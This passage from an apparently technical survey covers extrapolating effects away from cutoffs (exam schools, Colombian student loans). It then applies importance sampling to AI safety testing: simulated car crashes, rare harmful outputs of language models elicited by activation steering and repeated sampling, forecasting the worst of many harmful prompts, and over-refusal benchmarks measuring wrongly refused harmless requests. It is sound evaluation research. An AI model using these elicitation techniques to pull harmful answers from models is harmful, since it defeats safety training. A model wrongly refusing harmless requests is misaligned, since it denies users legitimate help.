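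The next step is to estimate how strongly later results depend on ability, with and without an offer. Without an offer, tenth-grade scores rose by 0.45 standard deviations for each unit of English ability and 0.60 for each unit of math ability. With an O'Bryant offer, they rose by only 0.28 and 0.35. An applicant one unit weaker than another in both subjects would therefore score 1.05 standard deviations lower without an offer but only 0.63 lower with one, so she would gain 0.42 more from an offer.

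Rokkanen applied the method to seventh-grade applicants, the group for which the covariate method had failed. Among applicants below each cutoff, he estimated that an offer would raise tenth-grade scores by 0.34 standard deviations at O'Bryant, 0.36 at Latin Academy and 0.28 at Latin School. Among those above the cutoffs, the estimates were −0.02, −0.01 and −0.09. For seventh- and eighth-grade scores, however, every estimate was negative on both sides of the cutoff, although several were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

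### Why the two Boston studies reach different conclusions

The two studies' results are more alike than their headline findings suggest. Both found gains for applicants who missed O'Bryant's cutoff and no clear gain for those who easily cleared Latin School's. They differ on how much the effect changes with distance from the cutoff. At O'Bryant, Angrist and Rokkanen's estimates hardly changed, while Rokkanen's rose from about 0.05 at the cutoff (not statistically significant) to an average of 0.34 below it.

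Some of this may be a real difference between the students, since those who enter in seventh grade spend longer at an exam school before the tenth-grade tests. The studies also cover different distances from the cutoff. Angrist and Rokkanen stopped 20 percentile points away, but Rokkanen included applicants at every rank, many of them far weaker. An effect that grows slowly as ability falls could look flat over 20 points and still be large for the weakest applicants.

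The larger gains that Rokkanen estimates depend more on his model, however. He assumes that results rise linearly with ability, so his estimates for the weakest applicants rely on a line fitted mostly to the much stronger students the schools admitted. This is the same kind of extrapolation as before, with ability in place of rank. Luck on the entrance exam could in principle put any student on either side of the cutoff, but very few weak students in a real sample will have been lucky enough to get in.

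The errors on different tests may also be related. Applicants take the reading and verbal sections together, so a child with a headache could do badly on both, and the model would underestimate the child's ability. The two sections correlate more strongly with each other than either does with the fourth-grade score. That could come from shared errors or from changes in children's abilities since fourth grade.

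As a check, Rokkanen took groups of applicants who had all received the same offer, or none, and split each group at an invented cutoff. He then used the students on each side to predict the results of those on the other. Since nothing changed at these cutoffs, a sound method should give estimates near zero, and his were small and statistically insignificant. This is good evidence that the model works over moderate distances. But the check can't confirm what an exam school would do for students weaker than almost anyone it has admitted, who would gain the most.

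### Borrowing outcomes from a group with another cutoff

Another approach, which doesn't require modeling ability, uses two groups that face different cutoffs for the same treatment. Between the cutoffs, people in one group get the treatment while people with the same score in the other group don't. An AI company that refused requests above different risk scores in two of its products would create this kind of data.

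Cattaneo, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs*, studied ACCES, a Colombian program of subsidized student loans (separate from the Ser Pilo Paga scholarship). Colombia ranks everyone who takes its high school exit exam from position 1, the best, to 1,000. Through 2008, students nationwide needed position 850 or better to qualify for a loan. After that, the cutoffs varied by year and region, and some students in 2009 and 2010 needed position 571 or better. A student at position 650 could get a loan under the 850 cutoff but not under the 571 cutoff.

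The two groups may differ in other ways, so comparing them directly would be risky. Cattaneo and colleagues assume instead that the difference between the groups' average outcomes without the treatment is the same at every score between the cutoffs. Economists often make a similar assumption about two places over time, which they call parallel trends. Let $L$ be the group with the lower cutoff $c_L$ and $H$ the group with the higher cutoff $c_H$, on a scale where higher scores are better. For any score $x$ between the two, the effect on group $L$ is

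$$\tau_L(x) = \mu_{1,L}(x) - \mu_{0,H}(x) - \big[\mu_{0,L}(c_L) - \mu_{0,H}(c_L)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the groups at the lower cutoff. Researchers can estimate it because neither the students in group $L$ who just missed that cutoff nor the students in group $H$ with the same score had access to loans.

At position 650, 75.6% of the earlier students enrolled in higher education, compared with 70.6% of the later ones, a difference of 5 percentage points. But at position 850, the enrollment rate without loans was 14.2 points lower for the earlier students (52.5%, compared with 66.7%). Subtracting that gap from 70.6% gives an estimate that about 56.4% of the earlier students at position 650 would have enrolled without loans, so access to a loan raised their enrollment by about 19 points (95% confidence interval: 8 to 34). The estimate at the 850 cutoff itself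 was 13.7 points. At 14 positions between the two cutoffs, the estimates ranged from about 14 to 25 points and were all statistically significant.

The effect therefore seems to persist a long way from the cutoff, provided the 14-point difference is constant. Cattaneo and colleagues could check this below position 850, where neither group could get a loan, and they found no sign that the difference changed with the score. But that check covers only the weakest 15% of students, and the method requires a constant difference up to position 571, which is above the weakest 40%. If other changes in the later years had mostly helped weaker students to enroll, the difference could have been smaller among stronger students. If it had disappeared by position 650, the effect there would be only 5 points. Limiting the data to 2007–2010 leaves less time for such changes, and it gave similar results.

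The method can also work downward from the higher cutoff, but the assumption is harder to believe. Researchers would have to assume that the difference between the groups' outcomes *with* the treatment is constant across scores. In effect, this also requires the treatment to work equally well in both groups, whereas the upward version only requires an assumption about outcomes without the treatment. Neither version can estimate effects at scores outside the range between the two cutoffs.

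### Choosing new cutoffs for the worst case

A government may care less about the effect at position 650 than about whether to move its cutoff there. Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai (2023), in *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs*, relax the constant-difference assumption and look for cutoffs that would do no harm even if the unknown outcomes were as bad as the relaxed assumption allows. If $d(x)$ is the difference between two groups under the same treatment, and $c$ is the nearest score at which data reveal it, they assume that

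$$|d(x) - d(c)| \le \lambda\,|x - c|.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives a constant difference again. A larger $\lambda$ lets the difference change with position, so the estimated effect becomes a range. Position 650 is 200 places from the 850 cutoff. If the difference can change by at most 0.05 percentage points per place, the 19-point effect becomes a range from 9 to 29 points, ignoring sampling error. If it can change by up to 0.1 points per place, the range is −1 to 39, so the sign is uncertain.

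The method then compares every possible cutoff for each group between the lowest and highest already in use. Lowering a group's cutoff gives the treatment to more people, and the method counts the effect on each of them at the bottom of its range. Raising it takes the treatment away from some people, and the method counts their loss at the top of the range. It picks the cutoffs with the best total. Because the present cutoffs are among the options and their results are known, the chosen cutoffs can't have a worse total than the present ones if the limit $\lambda$ is right.

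Zhang and colleagues applied this to ACCES loans in 23 Colombian departments (regions), which had different cutoffs in 2010. With $\lambda$ set to zero, the method lowered the cutoff in most departments but raised it a great deal in four. The loans had shown a statistically significant negative effect at the existing cutoff in only one of those four, Córdoba. In the other three, the method would have made many students ineligible for loans based on very weak evidence.

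They then estimated $\lambda$ from the data, using the steepest change in the difference between each pair of departments where both had the same treatment. The proposed changes became smaller, and Córdoba's became the largest. Multiplying the estimated limits by up to 8 moved the proposals closer to the existing cutoffs. The limits were already very loose, since the median of 0.0058 per place would let a difference in enrollment rates change by 58 percentage points over 100 places. At that rate, data from another department are almost no help in learning about students far from its cutoff.

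The safety guarantee covers only the average over all departments, so one department could end up worse off. It also applies only to large samples, and these departments had between 209 and 646 students each. Their estimated effects at the existing cutoffs ranged from −70 to +81 percentage points, and one estimate had a standard error of 111 points. Like Dong and Lewbel's prediction, the guarantee also assumes that people don't change their behavior when a cutoff moves.

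### Checks against randomized experiments

A randomized trial can show whether an extrapolated estimate is right. Researchers take a finished trial, invent a cutoff on some score, and discard the treated people on one side and the untreated people on the other. The remaining data resemble data from a regression discontinuity. The researchers extrapolate from them and compare the result with the trial's estimate for the same people, which uses the discarded data.

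Wing and Cook (2013), in *Strengthening the Regression Discontinuity Design Using Additional Design Elements*, did this with three cutoffs in each of three American states. The trial gave families money to support a disabled member and randomly assigned control of the spending to either the family or an administrator. The outcome was the share of the money spent on supporting that person.

Wing and Cook added a pretest, which measures the same outcome before anyone receives the treatment. It therefore shows how untreated outcomes vary with the score on both sides of the cutoff, serving the same purpose as the second group in the Colombian study. If untreated outcomes later follow the same curve, apart from a constant shift, researchers can use it to fill in the missing outcomes beyond the cutoff.

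The estimates beyond the cutoff were very similar to the trial's. Wing and Cook (2015) later summarized the work in *Strengthening the Regression Discontinuity Design* and reported that the pretest and the later untreated outcomes did vary with the score in similar ways. Using the pretest also brought the standard errors close to the trial's, while the basic design's were much larger.

A method can estimate effects away from the cutoff accurately because the case is easy. *The Comparative Regression Discontinuity (CRD) Design* (Tang, Cook and colleagues, 2017) tested one version of the design with a pretest and another with a separate untreated group. Both recovered the effect away from the cutoff. In the version with the separate group, however, untreated outcomes were probably unrelated to the score, so the method had little to correct. In the pretest version they were related to it, and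 the estimate was accurate because a model of the earlier and later outcomes predicted the missing untreated outcomes well.

Chaplin, Cook and colleagues (2018) gathered 15 comparisons between regression discontinuity and randomized trials, all made at the cutoff. Few studies have tested estimates further away, and most of those concern education.

The most detailed check uses a very large trial of disability benefits in the United States. Under the usual rules, people who earned more than a set amount after a trial period of work lost their whole benefit for the month. The treatment group instead lost $1 for every $2 earned above that amount. Chaplin, Tilley and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Regression Discontinuity and Regression Discontinuity as Alternatives to Randomized Controlled Trials*, invented cutoffs based on how long people had received benefits. They varied the cutoff, the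 outcome, the group of people and other choices to produce 3,600 estimates of the error, some from the basic design and some from a version that added earlier outcomes.

The average error was generally below 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. Individual estimates could miss by more, because the errors had a spread of about 0.02 to 0.07 even after Chaplin and colleagues allowed for sampling error. If the errors follow a bell curve around zero with a spread of 0.05, about one study in three will be off by more than 0.05, and one in twenty by more than 0.1, which is half of O'Bryant's gain in English.

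When earlier outcomes were added, errors seemed to be larger if those outcomes had a strongly curved relation to the running variable. In this trial the relation was mostly close to a straight line, which favored the method. The new rules also had no statistically significant effect on earnings, so for that outcome the comparison could show whether the methods find effects that aren't there, but not how well they estimate an effect that changes with distance from the cutoff.

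## Converting failure rates on selected cases into rates in ordinary use

Failure rates are easier to extend beyond borderline cases than the effects of scholarships are. Statisticians have a standard way to correct for a test whose mix of requests differs from ordinary use. It works if the test includes every kind of request and someone knows how common each kind is in ordinary use.

### Counting each result by how common its kind is

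In the earlier three-group example, borderline requests made up 0.9% of ordinary use but 90% of the test set. They are 100 times as common in the test, so each result on one of them should count for a hundredth. In general, let $w_k$ be the share of kind $k$ in ordinary use and $t_k$ its share of the test set. Each result on that kind gets the weight $w_k / t_k$. If $y_i$ is 1 when the model fails test $i$ and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate in ordinary use is

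$$\hat F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_{k(i)}}{t_{k(i)}}\, y_i .$$

Out of $n$ tests, about $n t_k$ are of kind $k$, and the model fails on a fraction $p_k$ of those, giving about $n t_k p_k$ failures. Multiplying this count by $w_k/t_k$ gives $n w_k p_k$, and dividing by $n$ gives $w_k p_k$, the term for kind $k$ in the weighted sum for ordinary use.

This is reweighting. When designers deliberately oversample some inputs and plan to correct for it, statisticians call the method importance sampling. It also works input by input. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ arrives in ordinary use, $Q(x)$ the probability that the test draws it, and $f(x)$ the probability that the model fails on it. Then

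$$F = \sum_x P(x)\, f(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\, f(x).$$

Owen (2018) explains in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lectures on simulation methods, that $Q(x)$ has to be above zero wherever $P(x)f(x)$ is. This is the same overlap condition, applied to inputs instead of people.

The example's test set doesn't meet this condition because it has no harmless requests. Borderline and harmful requests each get a weight of 0.01, so reweighting gives a failure rate of 0.18% for the old model and 0.09% for the new one. The true rates are 0.19% and 0.29%, so the reweighted comparison still favors the new model, even though it fails more often. No choice of weights can fix this, because there are no results on harmless requests to apply a weight to.

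Testers who know only the relative sizes of the weights often divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, which makes the gap harder to notice. This assumes that the tested kinds make up all of ordinary use, so here it returns the raw test scores of 18.1% and 9.1%.

Weighting by kind of request also can't correct for how designers chose the requests within a kind. Suppose the designers picked borderline requests that had defeated earlier models, and the old model fails on 20% of those requests but on only 5% of the borderline requests that users send. The reweighted estimate for borderline requests would then be four times too high, even if the shares were accurate.

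### How many harmless requests to test

Suppose a tester runs the new model on 3,000 harmless requests drawn at random from real ones, and it passes every time. If its failure probability on such requests is $p$, the chance of passing all of them is $(1-p)^{3000}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure probability at about $3/n$ after $n$ tests without a failure.

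Even a limit of 0.1% matters because it applies to 99% of traffic. Failures at that rate would add 0.099 percentage points to the overall failure rate, about enough to cancel the new model's advantage over the old one. So 3,000 clean tests are only just enough to rule out that the new model is worse.

Testers can also fix the number of tests for each kind in advance, estimate each $p_k$ separately and combine the estimates using the shares $w_k$. This is stratified sampling. With $n_k$ tests of kind $k$, the variance of the combined estimate is

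$$\sum_k \frac{w_k^2\, p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}.$$

The table applies this to four ways of spending 10,000 tests. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Harmless / borderline / harmful tests | Standard error, old model (true rate 0.19%) | Standard error, new model (true rate 0.29%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of traffic (about 9,900 / 90 / 10) | 0.044 | 0.054 |
| 5,000 / 4,500 / 500 | 0.015 | 0.063 |
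| 100 / 8,900 / 1,000 | 0.099 | 0.44 |
| 0 / 9,000 / 1,000 | No valid estimate | No valid estimate |

Moving about half the tests away from harmless requests makes the estimate for the old model three times as precise, because most of that model's failures are on borderline requests. The same change makes the estimate for the new model slightly less precise, because most of that model's failures are on harmless requests. The best design would use harmless requests for 73% of the old model's tests and 94% of the new model's. Testers can't know these percentages beforehand. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) makes the general point that the ideal sampling plan depends on the labels testers are trying to collect.

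### What large weights do to an estimate

The third row of the table satisfies the overlap condition but is still nearly useless. Harmless requests are 99% of traffic but only 1% of the tests, so each harmless test result has a weight of 99, and a single failure adds about 1 percentage point to the estimate. The new model has an 82% chance of failing none of the 100 harmless tests, which gives an estimate of about 0.09%. If it fails any of them, the estimate is at least 1.08%. The average over many repetitions would match the true rate of 0.29%, but no single estimate would be close to it.

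A standard warning sign is the effective sample size,

$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2},$$

where $r_i$ is the weight of result $i$. It equals $n$ if all weights are the same and falls as a few come to dominate. Here the 10,000 tests are worth about 102.

Owen gives the example of estimating the probability that a ten-step software project takes more than 70 days. That happened in only 2 of 10,000 ordinary simulations. He quadrupled the average length of every step and reweighted the results, but the effective sample size was 4.9, and one simulation carried 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four steps that determine the finishing date worked much better. With 200,000 simulations, it gave a probability of 0.0032% and reduced the variance by a factor of about 1,200. The distorted simulations have to produce the event in roughly the way it would really happen.

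A simple safeguard against large weights is to draw part of the test from ordinary use. If a tenth of the inputs come from ordinary use, no weight can exceed 10, however the designers choose the rest.

Pinterest uses reweighting every day to measure what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The system samples items with a probability based on their views and a risk score, plus a small constant that keeps every item's chance above zero. A language model labels the sample, and the system corrects the estimate for each item's chance of selection. Samples drawn using the risk score contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples of the same size drawn without it.

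In their simulations, sampling in proportion to the risk score made the confidence interval 46% narrower than sampling by views alone. Sampling by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as sampling by the score. When they made the risk score less accurate, the interval widened by up to 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value. An inaccurate risk score therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided that the designers know each item's chance of selection. An AI company could sample its recorded conversations in the same way. But if it draws only on conversations that earlier models handled badly, the others have no chance of selection.

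Grading errors need a separate correction from reweighting. If the grader catches a share $r$ of true failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of good responses, the true failure rate is the flagged rate minus $f$, divided by $r - f$. For example, if $r$ is 90%, $f$ is 0.1% and the flagged rate is 0.19%, the true rate is about 0.10%.

### Accelerated tests of self-driving cars

Autonomous vehicle research offers a strong example of importance sampling in safety testing. American drivers crash about 1.9 times per million miles, so showing that a vehicle is as safe as a human driver could take hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary driving. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) made the surrounding traffic much more dangerous, then corrected the results for the added danger.

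Feng and colleagues started with a traffic simulator built from recordings of real driving. Every tenth of a second, each simulated car near the test vehicle changes lane or picks one of 31 accelerations. The probability of each choice comes from the recordings and depends on the cars' positions and speeds. The researchers then trained a neural network to make one car more likely to perform a hostile maneuver, such as cutting in, at selected moments. The rest of the traffic behaves normally.

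If $s_j$ is the traffic situation at step $j$ and $u_j$ is what the surrounding cars do, the weight of a whole test drive is

$$\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} = \prod_j \frac{P(u_j \mid s_j)}{Q(u_j \mid s_j)}.$$

Suppose real drivers would cut in at a certain moment once in 10,000 times, and the test makes a car cut in once in ten. A crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash, because that is the ratio of the real probability to the test probability. Over a whole drive, a crash is weighted by the product of the ratios at each moment. The test doesn't change the traffic at most moments, so most of the ratios are 1, which keeps the product from becoming extremely large or small.

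On a two-lane highway, an ordinary simulation would need 190 million drives of 400 meters to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%. A simulation with the hostile traffic needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. Without retraining, the same traffic also sped up testing of a second vehicle model by a factor of about 1,000.

Feng and colleagues checked the correction by running 234 million simulated drives in ordinary traffic. The vehicle crashed in 0.000016% of these drives and in 0.32% of drives in hostile traffic, a rate about 20,000 times higher. After weighting, the crash rate from hostile traffic matched the rate from ordinary traffic, within the precision of the estimates. The results also matched for each type of crash, for impact speed and for near misses.

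More crashes didn't always mean a better test. In another version of the training, the network learned from traffic it was controlling. The crash rate rose steadily, but the weighted estimate came out too low.

The team also drove a real car on two test tracks while a simulator supplied virtual traffic. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests as they would have, by calculation, after 25 million and 21 million tests in ordinary traffic. Nobody could run that many tests with a real car, so this larger speed-up can't be checked directly. Even the simulated check compares the method with a model of ordinary driving, not with driving on public roads. The study varied other vehicles and road layouts but not conditions such as the weather, so the estimates leave out crashes that depend on ice.

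Later work has extended both parts of the method. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a method that adjusts the traffic during testing. According to CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), the simulations for Mcity, one of the two test tracks, use data from sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit, and the group plans to add sensors at more intersections.

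### What language-model testers usually lack

Feng and colleagues could calculate $P(x)$ for any drive because they had a model of traffic. Nobody has a comparable model of what people type to AI systems. A tester who invents a request about mixing cleaning products can't say whether one user in a thousand or one in a billion would send it, and so can't weight the result by how often the request occurs in ordinary use.

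A company with recorded conversations can sort a sample of them into kinds and estimate each kind's share, which it can use to weight the failure rates. It can also avoid weighting by replaying a random sample with the new model, as OpenAI does in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Outside testers seldom have such records.

Averaging failure rates across test prompts treats every prompt as equally common. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sends 90 prompts to each model many times, averages the failure rates and multiplies the average by the expected number of queries to predict the number of incidents. If the average is 1%, the prediction for a million queries is 10,000 incidents. That would be right only if users sent only requests like these 90, in equal numbers. Repeating each prompt gives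 a more precise average for the 90 prompts, but it doesn't show how often users send requests like them.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes the probability of each, so anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate the probability of a complete answer. This makes importance sampling, which requires such probabilities, possible for rare answers to a known prompt.

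### Rare answers to a known prompt

A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply on the thousandth attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

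To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they make a copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They do this by adding the average difference between the model's internal activations on unsafe and safe examples to the copy's activations as it writes. They then sample answers from the copy and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original would give a harmful answer.

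A very unsafe copy would produce many harmful answers, but not necessarily the ones the original would write. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) describes a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of samples needed is roughly $e^{D}$, where $D$ measures how far the distribution one samples from differs from the distribution of the events one wants to count. For text, the differences add up over tokens. If each token contributed 0.1, a 200-token answer would have $D = 20$ and require about 500 million samples. Angell and colleagues therefore limit the difference by mixing in the original model's probabilities, or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the settings in a trial run on a tenth of the requests.

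Their estimates generally agreed with direct counts while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the direct counts used 10,000 answers per request, and the comparison left out requests where the count was zero. This therefore shows little about the method's accuracy for probabilities far below one in 10,000, although it produces estimates as low as five in a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which most outside testers of commercial models don't have.

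*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, which removes the mismatch between it and the unsafe copy. The method periodically shifts effort toward unfinished answers that seem likely to end in a failure, judging by the model's internal representations, so the saving depends on whether failures can be recognized before they happen.

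### Extrapolating along a path between two models

A developer often has an earlier version of a model from before the training that made a failure rare. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the difference between the two versions to make the failure common again. If $P_M$ gives the earlier model's probabilities for the next token and $P_N$ the later model's, they sample from

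$$\log P_\alpha = \log P_M + \alpha\,(\log P_M - \log P_N) - \log Z_\alpha ,$$

where $Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $\alpha = -1$ gives the later model and $\alpha = 0$ the earlier one. Values above zero continue in the same direction and exaggerate whatever the training removed.

In the main example, Qwen3-8B has to complete a line of code that compares two secret tokens. It fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can reveal information about the secret. Two thousand attempts typically produce no failures in either version. At $\alpha = 4.5$, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed.

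The logarithm of the failure rate is roughly a straight line in $\alpha$ until failures become very common. If $R(\alpha)$ is the failure rate and $s$ the slope of its logarithm at a chosen point $\alpha^*$, the estimate at another point $\beta$ is

$$\hat R(\beta) = \hat R(\alpha^*)\, e^{(\beta - \alpha^*)\, s}.$$

An earlier version of the method estimated the slope $s$ from failure rates at several values of $\alpha$, but ALE needs the failure rate at only one, $\alpha^*$. ALE uses the token probabilities of each failed answer to calculate how quickly that answer becomes more likely as $\alpha$ increases, then averages this over all the failures to estimate $s$. It chooses $\alpha^*$ beforehand using a scan of how far the amplified model has moved from the earlier model, which doesn't require grading any answers.

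As with the scholarship, a small error in the slope matters more the further we extrapolate. Suppose the slope $s$ is 1.5 in the secret-token example. Extrapolating from 4.5 down to −1 then gives a failure rate of about 0.003%. With a slope of 1.7, it would be 0.001%.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested 41 cases in which they could also count failures directly, with some failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. In 37 of them, the extrapolated rate was within a factor of three of the direct count. They also reweighted the same answers, as Angell and colleagues do, which made it possible to compare reweighting with extrapolation.

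Reweighting did very well on short expressions, where a failure takes only one form. The results on longer code were mixed. In one case the later model failed about 1.2 times in 10,000, but none of the programs in which it failed appeared among the amplified model's failures. Two versions of reweighting gave estimates more than 60 times too low, while extrapolation was 31% too high. In another case, one rare failure appeared in the sample by chance with a large weight, and the estimate was 11 times too high.

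The overlap condition held in theory, since the amplified model could have written every missing program, but it failed in practice because 1,024 samples were too few to include them. Testers wouldn't have known this, because identifying the missing failures required the resource-intensive direct count.

Reweighting was always more accurate than extrapolation when the amplified model reproduced the right programs. In one such case, extrapolation gave an estimate five times too high, and elsewhere its estimate was eight times too low. Extrapolation fails if the line bends between the measured point and the target, or if the training didn't affect the failure in question. All the evidence comes from one small model writing short pieces of code.

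### Forecasting failures across many prompts

The methods so far estimate the risk from one prompt at a time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask how bad the worst prompt will be when a model receives far more prompts than its testers tried. They give each test prompt an elicitation probability $p$, the chance that it produces the unwanted behavior, and convert it to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line,

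$$\log(\text{share of prompts scoring above } \psi) = a\psi + b .$$

Setting the share to $1/n$ and solving for $\psi$ gives a forecast for the worst of $n$ prompts. Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. Under the straight-line assumption, it shrinks by a third of its current value each time the number of prompts rises tenfold. The worst of 10,000 prompts should therefore have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

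For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the others must have been very far off. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

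Forecasts from the bell curve were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. An underestimate can hide a real danger, whereas an overestimate mostly wastes effort. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring method that can penalize the two kinds of error differently.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling and grading answers. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted answers that contained key information, and its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

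The forecast assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and did not study what happens when the source changes. Their method corrects for a small sample of prompts but not for an unrepresentative one. Given 1,000 borderline prompts, it forecasts the worst result among 100,000 borderline prompts of the same sort, which gives little information about how the system would respond to 100,000 messages from ordinary users.

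### Kinds of prompt that nobody sampled

Even rewording a prompt can take it outside what a test covered. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the model under test. The estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million when it was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% when it was asked how xenophobic beliefs "can be most potently spread". A precise estimate for the first wording would therefore be a poor guide to how the model responds to people who ask the question in their own words.

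They then used 30% of the 7,725 rewrites to forecast the worst results among the rest, and the forecasts were accurate. But they split the rewrites at random, so nearly every request in the second group also had rewrites in the first. This shows that the method can predict results for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting them for new kinds of request. They suggest building a model of the ordinary prompts users send, like the one Feng and colleagues had for traffic.

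So far, researchers have had such a model only in artificial settings. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often random inputs would make small models produce a particular token. They defined eight sources of input exactly, so the probability of every input was known. Two methods based on importance sampling had the lowest average errors.

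A random sample of real conversations gives some protection against failures on kinds of request that nobody has thought of. If 3,000 sampled conversations contain no failures, the rule of three puts the overall failure rate below about 0.1%, whatever kinds of request cause the failures. Clean results on handpicked prompts could not justify that conclusion, however many there were. But suppose one conversation in 100,000 is of some unknown kind on which the model always fails. A sample of 3,000 would miss it 97% of the time, and a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 1,000 of these failures daily. The methods of Angell, Reichherzer and their colleagues could measure the failure precisely, but only after someone had thought of the prompt.

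## Experiments that test models near and far from the refusal boundary

Gondil's study of 300 requests covers clear cases as well as borderline ones. The requests span five levels of harm, from safe educational questions to prompts from AdvBench, a standard collection of clearly harmful requests. Gondil counted the models' refusals and also asked the models to predict them.

### Predicting refusals at five levels of harm

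Each model read a request and predicted whether it would refuse. Gondil then sent the same request in a new conversation, without the prediction, and checked whether the model refused. The predictions were correct 95.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B.

Gondil gives refusal rates for only two of the levels: 0.3% for "borderline" requests and 57% for "likely harmful" requests. Sonnet 4's predictions were wrong 9.0% of the time at the borderline level and 20.7% at the next level. With three wordings of each request, that is about 27 errors at the borderline level and 31 at the next. Sonnet 4 made 63 errors in all, so only about 5 came from the 450 predictions at the other three levels, an error rate of roughly 1%.

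The 9.0% error rate is surprisingly high. The models answered nearly every borderline request, so always predicting an answer would have been wrong only about 0.3% of the time. In 60 of its 63 errors, Sonnet 4 predicted that it would refuse but then answered.

Gondil also grouped requests by how often each model refused them, which measures distance from that model's boundary better than a label does. The table shows how often the predictions were correct.

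| Share of attempts the model refused | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–40% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| 60–80% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| 80–100% | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |

Accuracy drops in the middle rows partly because they mostly contain requests that a model refused in one or two of the three wordings. For such a request, a model that makes the same prediction for all three wordings can be right at most two-thirds of the time, and GPT-5.2 scored about that. The Claude models did better, so they must have predicted some of the differences between wordings.

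Even for requests it almost always answered, Llama wrongly predicted that it would refuse about 31% of the time. A model can therefore predict its own behavior poorly even when a request is far from the refusal boundary.

The boundary also depends on what counts as a refusal. GPT-5.2 often declines part of a request and helps with the rest. Gondil counted these replies as refusals. Counting only full refusals lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 88.9% to 56.8%.

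### Finding boundary prompts from a model's internal representations

Harm labels are a poor way to find borderline prompts, and sending thousands of prompts to see which ones a model refuses is inefficient. Pan and colleagues developed a more efficient method called RASS (Representation-Aware Safety Sampling). Before the model writes any answer, RASS looks for prompts that the model is likely to refuse wrongly.

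They first had a language model write harmful prompts and rewrite each one into several harmless prompts that still looked suspicious. Other models removed any that remained harmful. They then looked for harmless prompts that several models refused, and kept 120 in each language as reference examples, or anchors.

Let $h(x)$ be a model's internal representation of prompt $x$, taken at the last token and compressed into fewer dimensions. RASS calculates the average difference between the wrongly refused anchors and a set of harmful prompts:

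$$v = \bar h_{\text{wrongly refused}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}} .$$

It then scores every other prompt by how closely its own difference from a harmful reference prompt $s$ points in the same direction:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\big(h(x)-h(s)\big)\cdot v}{\lVert h(x)-h(s)\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

A score of 1 means the two directions are identical. Pan and colleagues built their test set, MORBench, from the 100 highest-scoring prompts for each of 12 categories in each of seven languages, or 8,400 prompts in total. The score measures direction, not distance to the boundary, so the evidence that these prompts are borderline has to come from how often models refuse them.

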